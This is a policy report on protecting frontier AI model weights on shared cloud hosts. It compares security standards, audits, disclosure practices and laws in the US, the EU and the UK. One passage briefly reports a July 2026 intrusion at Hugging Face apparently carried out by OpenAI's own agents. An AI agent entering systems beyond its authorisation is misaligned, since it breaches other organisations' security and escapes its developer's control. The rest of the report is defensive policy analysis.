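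The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology's SL5 Task Force, uses the same catalogue but is meant for much stronger attackers. The first version, from March 2026, covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as those for buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The institute's paper *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the present course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before developers reach SL5.

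NIST's own draft on AI data centres, by Guo and Tomlinson, is at an earlier stage and gives only basic recommendations. It leaves out buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff, which a separate project will cover. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for companies that provide or use AI services. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* counts 243 control objectives in an earlier version, including a group on model security. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (June 2026) explain how an auditor should check a cloud provider against the matrix.

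| Document | Status | Attackers or risks | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 framework, RAND | Research report, August 2026 | Organised cybercrime and insiders | Whoever stores or runs the weights |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Developers, data centre operators and chip makers, perhaps with government help |
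| Draft SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson | Initial public draft, July 2026 | A wide range, from industrial spies to states | Mainly data centre operators |
| AI Controls Matrix, Cloud Security Alliance | Version 1.1 audit guidelines, June 2026 | General security, privacy and compliance risks | Cloud providers, other AI service providers and customers |

None of these documents binds a private company by itself, but a customer can write one into a contract, and a government can require one by law or as a condition of purchase.

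### Standards and shared machines

Guo and Tomlinson treat sharing between tenants as a threat in its own right. They list data leaks, side channels, attacks through power or heat, and tenants that use up shared resources. The Cloud Security Alliance says an audit of a cloud provider should cover tenant isolation.

The SL5 standard would take the most valuable weights off ordinary shared clouds. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of published research. The weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", small isolated networks that run only approved and signed software, within a larger network that has no outside connections. Only people with the highest level of vetting could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

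Each enclave would occupy a single building and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Transfers above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. The task force admits that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and asks for ideas for avoiding this. A developer could hardly follow these rules on a normal cloud host, though a cloud provider could build a separate facility for it.

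Developers could not reach SL5 without the chip makers either. The standard requires accelerators that can block access by the host machine without relying on its processor. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the processor's protected area for this, and the physical attacks of 2025 broke into such areas. Designing the missing features takes years, so a developer has to influence chip makers' plans long before it needs the chips.

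Older standards have gaps even for unshared data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a centre that trains frontier models. These standards depend on defenders being able to inspect traffic at certain points, but the links between accelerators have no such points. The standards also do not adequately cover checkpoint protection, and the usual monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of data.

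The foundation covers only training centres with one owner and one tenant. It expects other forms of ownership and use to complicate the problem, so the gaps on shared clouds are probably at least as large. A developer may therefore learn little from a SOC 2 certificate about whether its provider has properly partitioned the links between accelerators.

RAND's SL3 framework looks like the most practical starting point for a developer on a shared cloud, because it is specifically about weights and an organisation can introduce it within a year. But the provider would also have to apply the controls to its own systems and let someone test them.

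### The payment card standard

The payment card industry has had a similar standard for about twenty years. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require businesses that handle card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. They enforce it through contracts with banks, which have contracts with shops and payment companies. If a shop does not comply, the network can fine its bank, and the bank can pass the fine on to the shop.

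Providers that host several such businesses on shared systems must also keep each customer out of the others' data and the provider's own systems, and they may not enter a customer's environment without permission. They must keep logs for each customer, support a prompt investigation after a breach and give customers a way to report incidents and flaws. Since March 2025 they have had to test the separation between customers at least every six months by trying to break through it.

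An approved outside assessor examines large providers every year. The provider normally chooses and pays the assessor, which creates the conflict of interest that Anderson criticised in the Common Criteria. Smaller providers can often assess themselves.

It is hard to tell how much these rules have achieved, because no public study seems to isolate the effect of the duties on shared hosting. The standard as a whole has a mixed record. The payment processor Heartland and the retailer Target had both passed assessments before the huge thefts of card data they disclosed in 2009 and 2013. Defenders of the standard usually reply that a breached company must have stopped complying after its assessment. That may often be true, but treating every breach as proof of non-compliance would rule out any breach as evidence against the standard.

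Card theft is also easier to discover than weight theft. When thieves use stolen cards, banks can look for a shop where all the cards were used before the fraud. A thief who runs a stolen model in private leaves no such trail. A standard for weights would therefore have to be based more on tests and less on evidence from actual losses.

The six-monthly break-in test seems the part most worth copying, since it checks the barrier itself. Cloud providers could enforce a standard on tenants much as the card networks do on shops. Enforcing one on the providers is harder because no company has similar power over them. But developers that sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars could ask all three large providers for the same tests.

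### Checking shared components once

The Cloud Security Alliance calls for an independent assessment of a cloud provider at least once a year. Auditors should check whether the provider corrects the problems they find and whether it tells users about the risks. Many of the audit steps consist of examining policies and procedures, so a provider with well-written policies but weak isolation could pass them. Other steps go further; to check how a provider develops software, for example, auditors inspect code samples, security test reports and evidence of repairs.

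Even a thorough audit can quickly become outdated. An auditor who in July 2026 approved error-correcting memory as sufficient protection against Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards would have had to reconsider in August, when GPUThor appeared. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits record a single moment, while AI systems change constantly, and they recommend automatic monitoring that shows compliance in real time.

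A service that combines several companies' products needs several audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* tell auditors to check how such a service coordinates audits and shares evidence between vendors. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to confirm that contracts require vendors to be audited, and to check whether the customer's policy clearly sets out the cloud provider's responsibilities. A model in a cloud catalogue involves a similar division between companies, so its developer and provider could use a similar arrangement.

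Companies that use the same parts, such as accelerators, could also split the cost of a single joint examination. IAPS notes that accelerator designs are secret and hard for independent researchers to study, and the Foundation for American Innovation observes that buyers have little bargaining power because there are so few suppliers. A group of large buyers might get access to designs that a chip maker would refuse to show any one of them.

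A joint examination can find flaws in the design, but it cannot show that nobody tampered with a particular delivery. Under the SL5 standard, each organisation tests a sample of its accelerators before accepting them. If a fraction f of the chips have been altered and the buyer tests n of them at random, the chance of including at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one altered chip, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The test must also be able to recognise the alteration. Buyers can share the cost of developing that test, but each must run it on its own chips.

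### Sharing threats and near misses

A company that learns how attackers got into its systems can help other companies keep them out, but it gains little from sharing what it learned and may damage its reputation. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and not with a foreign government. IAPS wants AI companies and governments to share information on incidents and near misses. Near misses are useful because successful weight thefts may be too rare, or too well hidden, to learn much from.

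IAPS also expects that more visibility would push companies to improve their security to avoid embarrassment. The same fear discourages them from reporting voluntarily. A scheme could reduce this conflict by sending its members the technical details without the victim's name, though buyers would then learn nothing about the victim's security.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. The agreement covers the three largest cloud providers and two of the developers that depend on them. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed a broader information-sharing centre for AI, like those that banks and electricity companies already have. Such a centre could also include smaller cloud providers and model hubs.

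If Hugging Face had been able to send traces of the July 2026 intrusion to all the large developers at once, OpenAI might have recognised the intruders as its own agents sooner. That would have helped with the response but would not have prevented the intrusion.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave American companies protection from certain lawsuits and from competition law when they shared signs of an attack with one another or with the federal government. According to the Atlantic Council, the law lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress then extended it only through September 2026, and attempts at a longer renewal stalled. Unless Congress has acted since, the protection has lapsed again. Companies can still share information without it, but their lawyers have more reason to advise against it.

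### Public records of cloud flaws

Flaws in ordinary software usually receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue. The container escapes that Wiz found have CVE numbers. Flaws in a cloud provider's own systems often do not, because the provider can fix them without customers doing anything. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers disclose these flaws too, but the Atlantic Council finds that providers still do not disclose them comprehensively. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws, but they decide for themselves which flaws are critical.

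When a provider fixes a flaw without disclosing it, developers cannot check their logs for signs of theft because they do not know which weeks to examine or what to look for. Buyers also cannot compare providers' security records.

The US government's public warnings also depend on CVE numbers. Its cybersecurity agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and a flaw without a number cannot appear there. In March 2026 the list contained 1,551 flaws, fewer than one in 200 of the 339,010 in the national database. The list is short enough to help companies decide what to fix first, but it can miss an exploited cloud flaw. Submissions to the national database rose by 32% in 2024, and NIST acknowledged in early 2025 that its backlog was still growing.

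Providers also learn from researchers they pay to report flaws. Google's cloud programme paid about $3.6 million over a year, according to the Atlantic Council. But each provider runs its own programme, and nobody systematically checks whether a flaw found at one provider also exists at the others. The same flaw may often exist at several providers, because clouds have similar designs and share open-source software, such as Nvidia's container toolkit. Wiz, for example, found permission mistakes on several AI platforms.

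Two projects fill part of the gap. Wiz supports a public database of known cloud flaws, and the industry group ONUG has developed a common format for security notices. Providers don't have to take part in either. Auditors might have more influence, since the Cloud Security Alliance tells them in its guidelines to check how a provider informs customers of flaws in shared services.

More disclosure has risks. Details of a flaw can help attackers if other providers have not yet fixed it, so a provider should warn the others privately before publishing. Customers may also wrongly conclude that a provider that looks hard for flaws and reports them all is less secure than one that hardly looks. The number of reported flaws is therefore a poor basis for ranking providers, and customers would learn more from how long each provider takes to fix them.

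### Weak standards, free riders and competition law

Companies that write their own standard may agree only on what they all do already. The SL5 draft does not look like such a compromise, even though people from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. It calls for an isolated network, vetted staff and a ban on fast connections between enclaves, which would disrupt the companies' work a great deal. But being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement, and no developer has to adopt the draft. Nevo reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Companies may therefore ignore a strict standard, or adopt a lenient one that achieves little.

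A lenient standard could do harm if buyers took its certificate as proof that a provider was secure enough for any purpose. Separate levels reduce this danger, because a provider cannot use an SL2 certificate to satisfy a contract that requires SL3.

Free riding seems to be a smaller problem in writing standards than in following them. RAND paid for its SL3 research from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and the SL5 Task Force belongs to a nonprofit, so developers did not have to wait for a competitor to pay. But once a standard exists, a developer can let its rivals pay to comply while it releases models faster. Similarly, members of a scheme for sharing warnings can read everyone else's and contribute none. The scheme can limit access for members that never report anything, but it cannot easily tell a secretive member from one that has had no incidents.

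Competition law is a concern for some joint schemes but probably not for most of those discussed here. In 2014, before the information-sharing act, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. An openly written standard that any company can meet should also be fairly safe. The risk grows if rivals use security meetings to discuss prices or release dates, or if large providers set a rule that mainly shuts out small ones. A joint demand by the largest buyers for changes to a chip would need careful legal advice.

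Even an honestly written and enforced standard would probably leave out protection that mainly benefits the public. When such protection costs developers more than it saves them, as in the earlier example of a dedicated machine, they would all vote against requiring it.

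## What do laws and public buyers require?

Governments can require protection that companies would not buy for themselves, and several have begun to. AI laws now mention model weights, but they apply to developers, not to the companies that host the weights. Hosts must follow cloud security laws, which treat weights like any other customer file. A US government purchasing scheme comes closest to requiring cloud providers to protect tenants from one another, but it applies only to providers seeking federal customers.

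### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A model's "provider" under the Act is the company that puts it on the market, which is normally the developer rather than the cloud company.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the developer to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory note to the Act, lists model theft and accidental leaks among the dangers. It suggests securing weights and servers throughout the model's life, through measures such as physical access controls. This wording does not exempt rented servers, so a developer on a shared cloud is responsible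 for machines it does not control and needs a contract that requires the cloud provider to protect them.

A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives "adequate" a more definite meaning. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Its security part expects them to defend against at least insiders and attackers who do not work for a state. The measures for unreleased weights include:

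- a register of every device and location where the weights are stored;
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory;
- confidential computing during use, where appropriate;
- strict limits on who may enter the data centre, and regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices.

On a rented cluster, only the cloud provider can carry out the last of these. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all signed the code, but as developers of their own models, so their signatures do not commit them to protecting a customer's weights. The security part also exempts any model less capable than one anybody can download. The exemption makes sense for the public, since a thief gains little dangerous capability from such a model, but its owner could still lose a lot of money.

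The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with sales of €20 billion, that is

0.03 × €20,000 million = €600 million.

An incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information can also lead to a fine. The Commission could use such a request to ask a developer which clouds hold its weights and what isolation terms its contracts include. But these powers apply to the company responsible for the model and do not let the Commission inspect a data centre whose owner merely hosts it. Developers of models launched before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

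### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework that includes how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". Another tenant on the same cloud or a dishonest technician at the cloud provider would presumably count as an external party.

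The law doesn't define "unreleased". The most natural reading covers all weights the developer has not published, including those of a closed model that customers use over the internet. A narrower reading covers only models that have not yet been launched. That would leave out the copies on ordinary serving hosts, which are probably the most numerous.

The law sets no minimum level of protection. A developer has to follow its own framework, but it decides how demanding the framework is and may redact parts of the public version for security reasons. Customers may therefore learn little about how the developer protects its weights on other companies' machines.

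A developer must report a theft of weights to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but only if the theft results in death or injury. Copying weights usually hurts nobody at the time, so a developer could have its best model stolen without having to report the theft. Developers must separately report harm from a catastrophe that the model helped to cause.

California sends no inspectors to check the protection. An earlier draft of the law would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. A later California Legislature analysis lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That maximum applies to each violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. By comparison, in the earlier two-tenant example, both tenants protected themselves only when the charge exceeded $25 million.

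New York weakened its law in a similar way. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 called for "reasonable" technical, administrative and physical security (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). It listed unauthorised access to model weights as a reportable incident and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). The governor had already negotiated changes with lawmakers, and signed them on 27 March 2026 (dates from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final act leaves out third-party audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

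The replacement text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's wording on unreleased weights and also requires developers to report a theft only after death or injury. They have 72 hours to report. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it.

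The act also does not stop a developer from arguing that another company is responsible for the harm. If a theft began with a flaw in the control plane, the developer could blame its cloud provider, which has no duties under the act as a host. The new office can write rules that require more reporting, and could perhaps use this power to ask developers where they keep their weights.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York laws as an example of states harmonising their rules. Harmonised rules are cheaper to follow, but if other states closely copy the California and New York laws, they will also copy the gap for thefts that injure nobody.

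### European rules for cloud providers

The EU's NIS2 directive covers many important industries, including cloud services and data centres. Each member state writes it into national law. The directive requires cloud providers to manage their security risks, and a more detailed EU regulation adds further requirements, including on access control, network segmentation and suppliers. National authorities can inspect large providers without waiting for an incident. The maximum fine for these providers must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

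NIS2's reporting rule is more useful for weight theft than the American reporting rules, although NIS2 does not mention model weights and training AI models does not by itself bring a developer under it. A cloud provider has to report an incident if a suspected attack compromises the confidentiality of data in its service, even if no one is hurt. It must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

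DORA, which has applied since January 2025, protects the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial companies. It requires their contracts with important cloud suppliers to include rights of access and audit. On a shared cloud, one customer's audit could expose another customer's data, so DORA lets the financial company and its supplier agree on a different form of assurance when an audit would affect other clients' rights. Several financial companies can also jointly test a supplier they share.

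In November 2025, European regulators named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Regulators can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. These penalties do not apply to a supplier that rejects a recommendation, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial companies stop using it.

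A bank that keeps its own fine-tuned model on a cloud would get these protections for the model's weights. An AI developer on the same cloud has such audit rights only if it negotiates them, but it may benefit indirectly if the bank's regulators make the provider fix a hypervisor that both customers use.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend existing security rules, which already cover cloud services, to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt (ten if they serve only their owner), companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. They would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72 hours. The largest fines would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill is meant to keep important services secure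 and running, and like NIS2 it does not single out model weights.

### Selling to the US government

The US government requires much of the same security through its purchasing. Cloud services that handle federal data generally need FedRAMP authorisation. Mitch and colleagues explain that the programme sorts services into low, moderate and high impact levels, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data. A provider that stops complying can lose its authorisation and therefore its federal customers.

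FedRAMP takes its controls from NIST's general catalogue. At the moderate and high levels, one control requires the provider to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared system resources. This should include transfers through data left in accelerator memory. The control protects every tenant of the service, including those with no connection to the government. It does not cover covert channels, in which programs use shared hardware to pass hidden signals.

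An authorisation covers only particular services, and providers often run separate regions for government customers. A developer that trains its models on the same provider's other services may get no benefit from the authorisation.

The authorisation also does not cover the developer's own systems. Mitch and colleagues point out that agencies can use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved clouds, although the full set of controls does not apply to the systems on which the companies develop those models. An attacker could therefore steal the same weights from a training cluster instead of from the well-protected government service.

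Other American rules have closed a similar gap by extending requirements to data held by outside cloud providers. A defence contractor that stores protected military information with such a provider must ensure that the provider meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level. Under the health privacy law HIPAA, a cloud provider that stores patient records for a hospital becomes directly subject to some of the law's rules. No comparable rule covers model weights in general.

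### Identity checks and export controls

The think tank CNAS (2023) proposed requiring data centres capable of producing the most advanced models to meet minimum security standards and check who was using large amounts of computing power.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department did not issue a final rule in 2024 or 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, but an older order on identity checks remained.

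Identity checks would have made it harder for an attacker to rent an account next to a developer. They raise r, the cost of renting, in the earlier formula for the cheapest attack, min(r, n) + b. If r rises from $100 to $10,000 but breaking into a careless neighbour's account costs $2,000 (n), the attacker will do that instead, and the whole attack costs only $1,900 more. Checks on new customers therefore work best if existing customers also have strong logins. The proposal would also have done nothing about an attacker who rents through an American company.

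In January 2025 the department issued a rule that put weights themselves under export control. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to many countries, which would have given the government a say over which foreign data centres could hold them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

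Even if the export rule had been in force, it would mainly have governed where developers chose to send their weights. Its licence requirement would not have stopped a thief, and a developer could have kept weights on a badly isolated host inside the United States without breaking the rule.

### Gaps and overlaps

If an attacker escaped from a container on a shared host in the EU and copied the weights of a leading American model, but nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft under California's law or, once it takes effect, New York's. If the developer had signed the EU's code, it would have five days to tell the Commission's AI Office about a serious breach of this kind. The cloud provider would have to warn a national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours.

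The AI Office may then know which frontier model the thief took, and the cybersecurity authority may know how isolation failed, without either knowing what the other knows. If the attacker got in through a careless tenant's account, none of these laws would normally have required that tenant to protect the other tenants.

| Rules | Who has duties | Weights on someone else's machines | Who checks | Main sanction |
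|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Covered, but the developer must arrange the protection | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m |
| NIS2 | Cloud providers and other important companies | Only as customer data | National authorities | Maximum of at least 2% of turnover or €10m for large providers |
| DORA | Financial companies; some oversight of critical suppliers | Only a financial company's own | Financial regulators | For suppliers that don't cooperate, up to 1% of daily turnover per day |
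| California SB 53 | Large developers | "Unreleased" weights, under the developer's own framework | Attorney General, after a violation | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | As in California | New state office and Attorney General | $1m, then $3m |
| UK bill, as introduced | Cloud providers, data centres, some suppliers | Only as customer data | Sector regulators | £17m or 4% of turnover |
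| FedRAMP | Clouds that serve federal agencies | Only within authorised services | Outside assessors and the government | Loss of authorisation |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can fall under laws for both model developers and cloud providers, since each develops models and runs a cloud. A regulator using the AI Act to examine how Google protects Gemini's weights would learn a lot about Google's data centres. But it could not use the same powers to make Google protect Claude's weights there equally well. It could only press Anthropic to negotiate for that protection.

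### RAND's four options

In the RAND study cited earlier, Mitch and colleagues use existing American security regimes to design four ways to improve developers' security. They interviewed 17 people from government, industry and cybersecurity, though few worked at AI companies at the time.

The first option is a law requiring developers to meet security standards, with stricter rules for models trained with more computing power. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against foreign states and accept government break-in tests. The second option would extend FedRAMP to developers whose models federal agencies use. Under the third, an industry body would certify developers that volunteer, and could publicly withdraw the certificate. Under the fourth, the government would help developers with standards, warnings about attackers, break-in tests and staff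 vetting, but there would be no common requirements.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the RAND team's judgement. The team could not conclude which kind of regime works best because there was too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are.

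The study's examples show how much a regime depends on outside checks, which weakens the case for the two options that rely most on goodwill. When the US health department began auditing a sample of organisations under HIPAA, it found widespread failures to comply that self-assessments had missed. A 2019 audit of defence contractors, which had been vouching for their own security, found missing multifactor authentication and other basic faults. The electricity industry's voluntary standards also proved too weak, and in 2005 Congress made such standards enforceable.

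Government oversight can also fail. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. Auditors found in 2020 that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. That programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023. Delays in FedRAMP have led some agencies to use cloud services without authorisation. The high ratings for mandatory standards therefore seem to rest on the assumption that the regulator has enough staff and the legislature keeps the law in force.

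### Applying the options to shared hosts

All four options target developers, and each is harder to apply when the host is shared. Under mandatory standards, inspectors would visit sites and government testers would attack the systems around a model. If those systems belong to a cloud provider, the developer cannot let testers attack a hypervisor that other customers are using. The law would have to bind the provider too, or allow developers to keep their weights only with providers that accept such tests.

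The options also do little about careless customers who share the same cloud. RAND's mandatory scheme sorts companies by how much computing power they use for training, so it would not cover an online shop that trains no models. RAND describes how payment companies and electricity firms adopted common rules because one weak member could endanger the rest, but on a cloud the provider is better placed than an AI regulator to enforce such rules.

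Penalties that take account of a company's size have a similar weakness. In RAND's example, a critical violation costs $10 million plus $5 million a day, so the penalty passes $25 million on the fourth day. But RAND suggests capping the total at a share of annual revenue, for instance 2%. A company with revenue of $500 million would then pay at most

0.02 × $500 million = $10 million.

That cap avoids ruining small companies, but small tenants are also the ones with the least financial reason to protect their neighbours.

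Federal authorisation fits shared hosts best because FedRAMP already examines cloud providers and the new scheme would add developers. Together they could cover both sides of the shared responsibility model, but only for developers that want federal customers. The scheme would also have to cover every copy of a model's weights, including those on commercial clouds.

An industry body would gain cloud providers' technical knowledge if they joined, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft would then help write rules for their own data centres and for developers that compete with them. Voluntary collaboration has the fewest conflicts of interest of this kind, and the government could usefully send its warnings to cloud providers as well as developers. However, developers could not use voluntary collaboration to make a provider improve its isolation.

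### Fixed costs and the largest firms

Some compliance costs are the same for companies of any size. If a security regime cost every developer $30 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $30 billion in sales and 10% at one with $300 million. Mitch and colleagues report that many small businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the security rules for defence contracts as a significant barrier, and that some avoid those contracts altogether.

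The cost of authorisation is also harder for small cloud providers to recover. Suppose it is $10 million a year. A provider with 1,000 business customers would need $10,000 from each, while a specialist GPU cloud with 20 customers would need $500,000 from each. If the law allowed developers to keep valuable weights only on authorised clouds, many developers would probably move to the three largest providers. Those providers may well have better security than most, but a single flaw in one of their control planes would then endanger more developers' weights.

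Exempting small firms from security requirements reduces their burden but leaves their weights less protected. In California, for example, a company with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to publish a security framework, even if its model is powerful.

Giving the host more of the duties would ease this problem for small developers, because a host can spread its fixed costs over all its customers. For small clouds, the government could offer free advice and training, as it does for small defence contractors, or pay part of the cost of a first assessment. Either would probably be safer than exempting small clouds from the break-in tests, because even a cloud with few customers may hold weights that an attacker wants.
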